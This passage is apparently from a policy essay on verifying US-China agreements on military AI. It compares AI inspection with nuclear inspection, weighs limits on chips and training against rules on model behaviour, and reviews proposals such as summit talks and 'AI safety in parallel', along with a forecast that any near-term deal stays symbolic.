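*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) questions the comparison with nuclear inspections. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no similar method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens, and techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not mature enough to give evidence all experts would accept.

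The objection is strong against an agreement requiring models to behave safely, because two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it complied. It is weaker against a limit on chips or training, because inspectors can measure chips, electric current and network traffic. But a limit on training reduces danger only if larger runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer. MIRI researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so a fixed limit would soon allow much more capable models.

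Other skeptics see politics as a bigger obstacle than technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned in July 2026 that rivalry over chips, companies and military power would make any US–Chinese discussion of AI safety vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and verification. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, but that mistrust and accusations of AI theft stood in the way.

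Several researchers have proposed steps that would not expose either country's models. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) recommended putting AI on the agenda of a presidential summit and opening official talks on military AI. The two countries' presidents have since discussed AI at three summits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel," in which each country improves its own safety work and shares selected information about new threats and tests for dangerous abilities. The governments would not have to open their data centers, but they also would not learn whether the other side was using the tests.

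*Symbolism over Substance*, a mid-2026 assessment by the British research institute BISI, makes the most specific forecast. It predicts that any AI deal in the following three to twelve months would focus on common interests such as safety and guardrails, and calls further cooperation unlikely because of American concern about Chinese technology theft. The incident channel agreed in September fits this forecast, as does the American account of the November understanding on military decisions. The forecast period runs into 2027, but an agreement to admit inspectors to data centers before it ends would go well beyond anything either government has announced.
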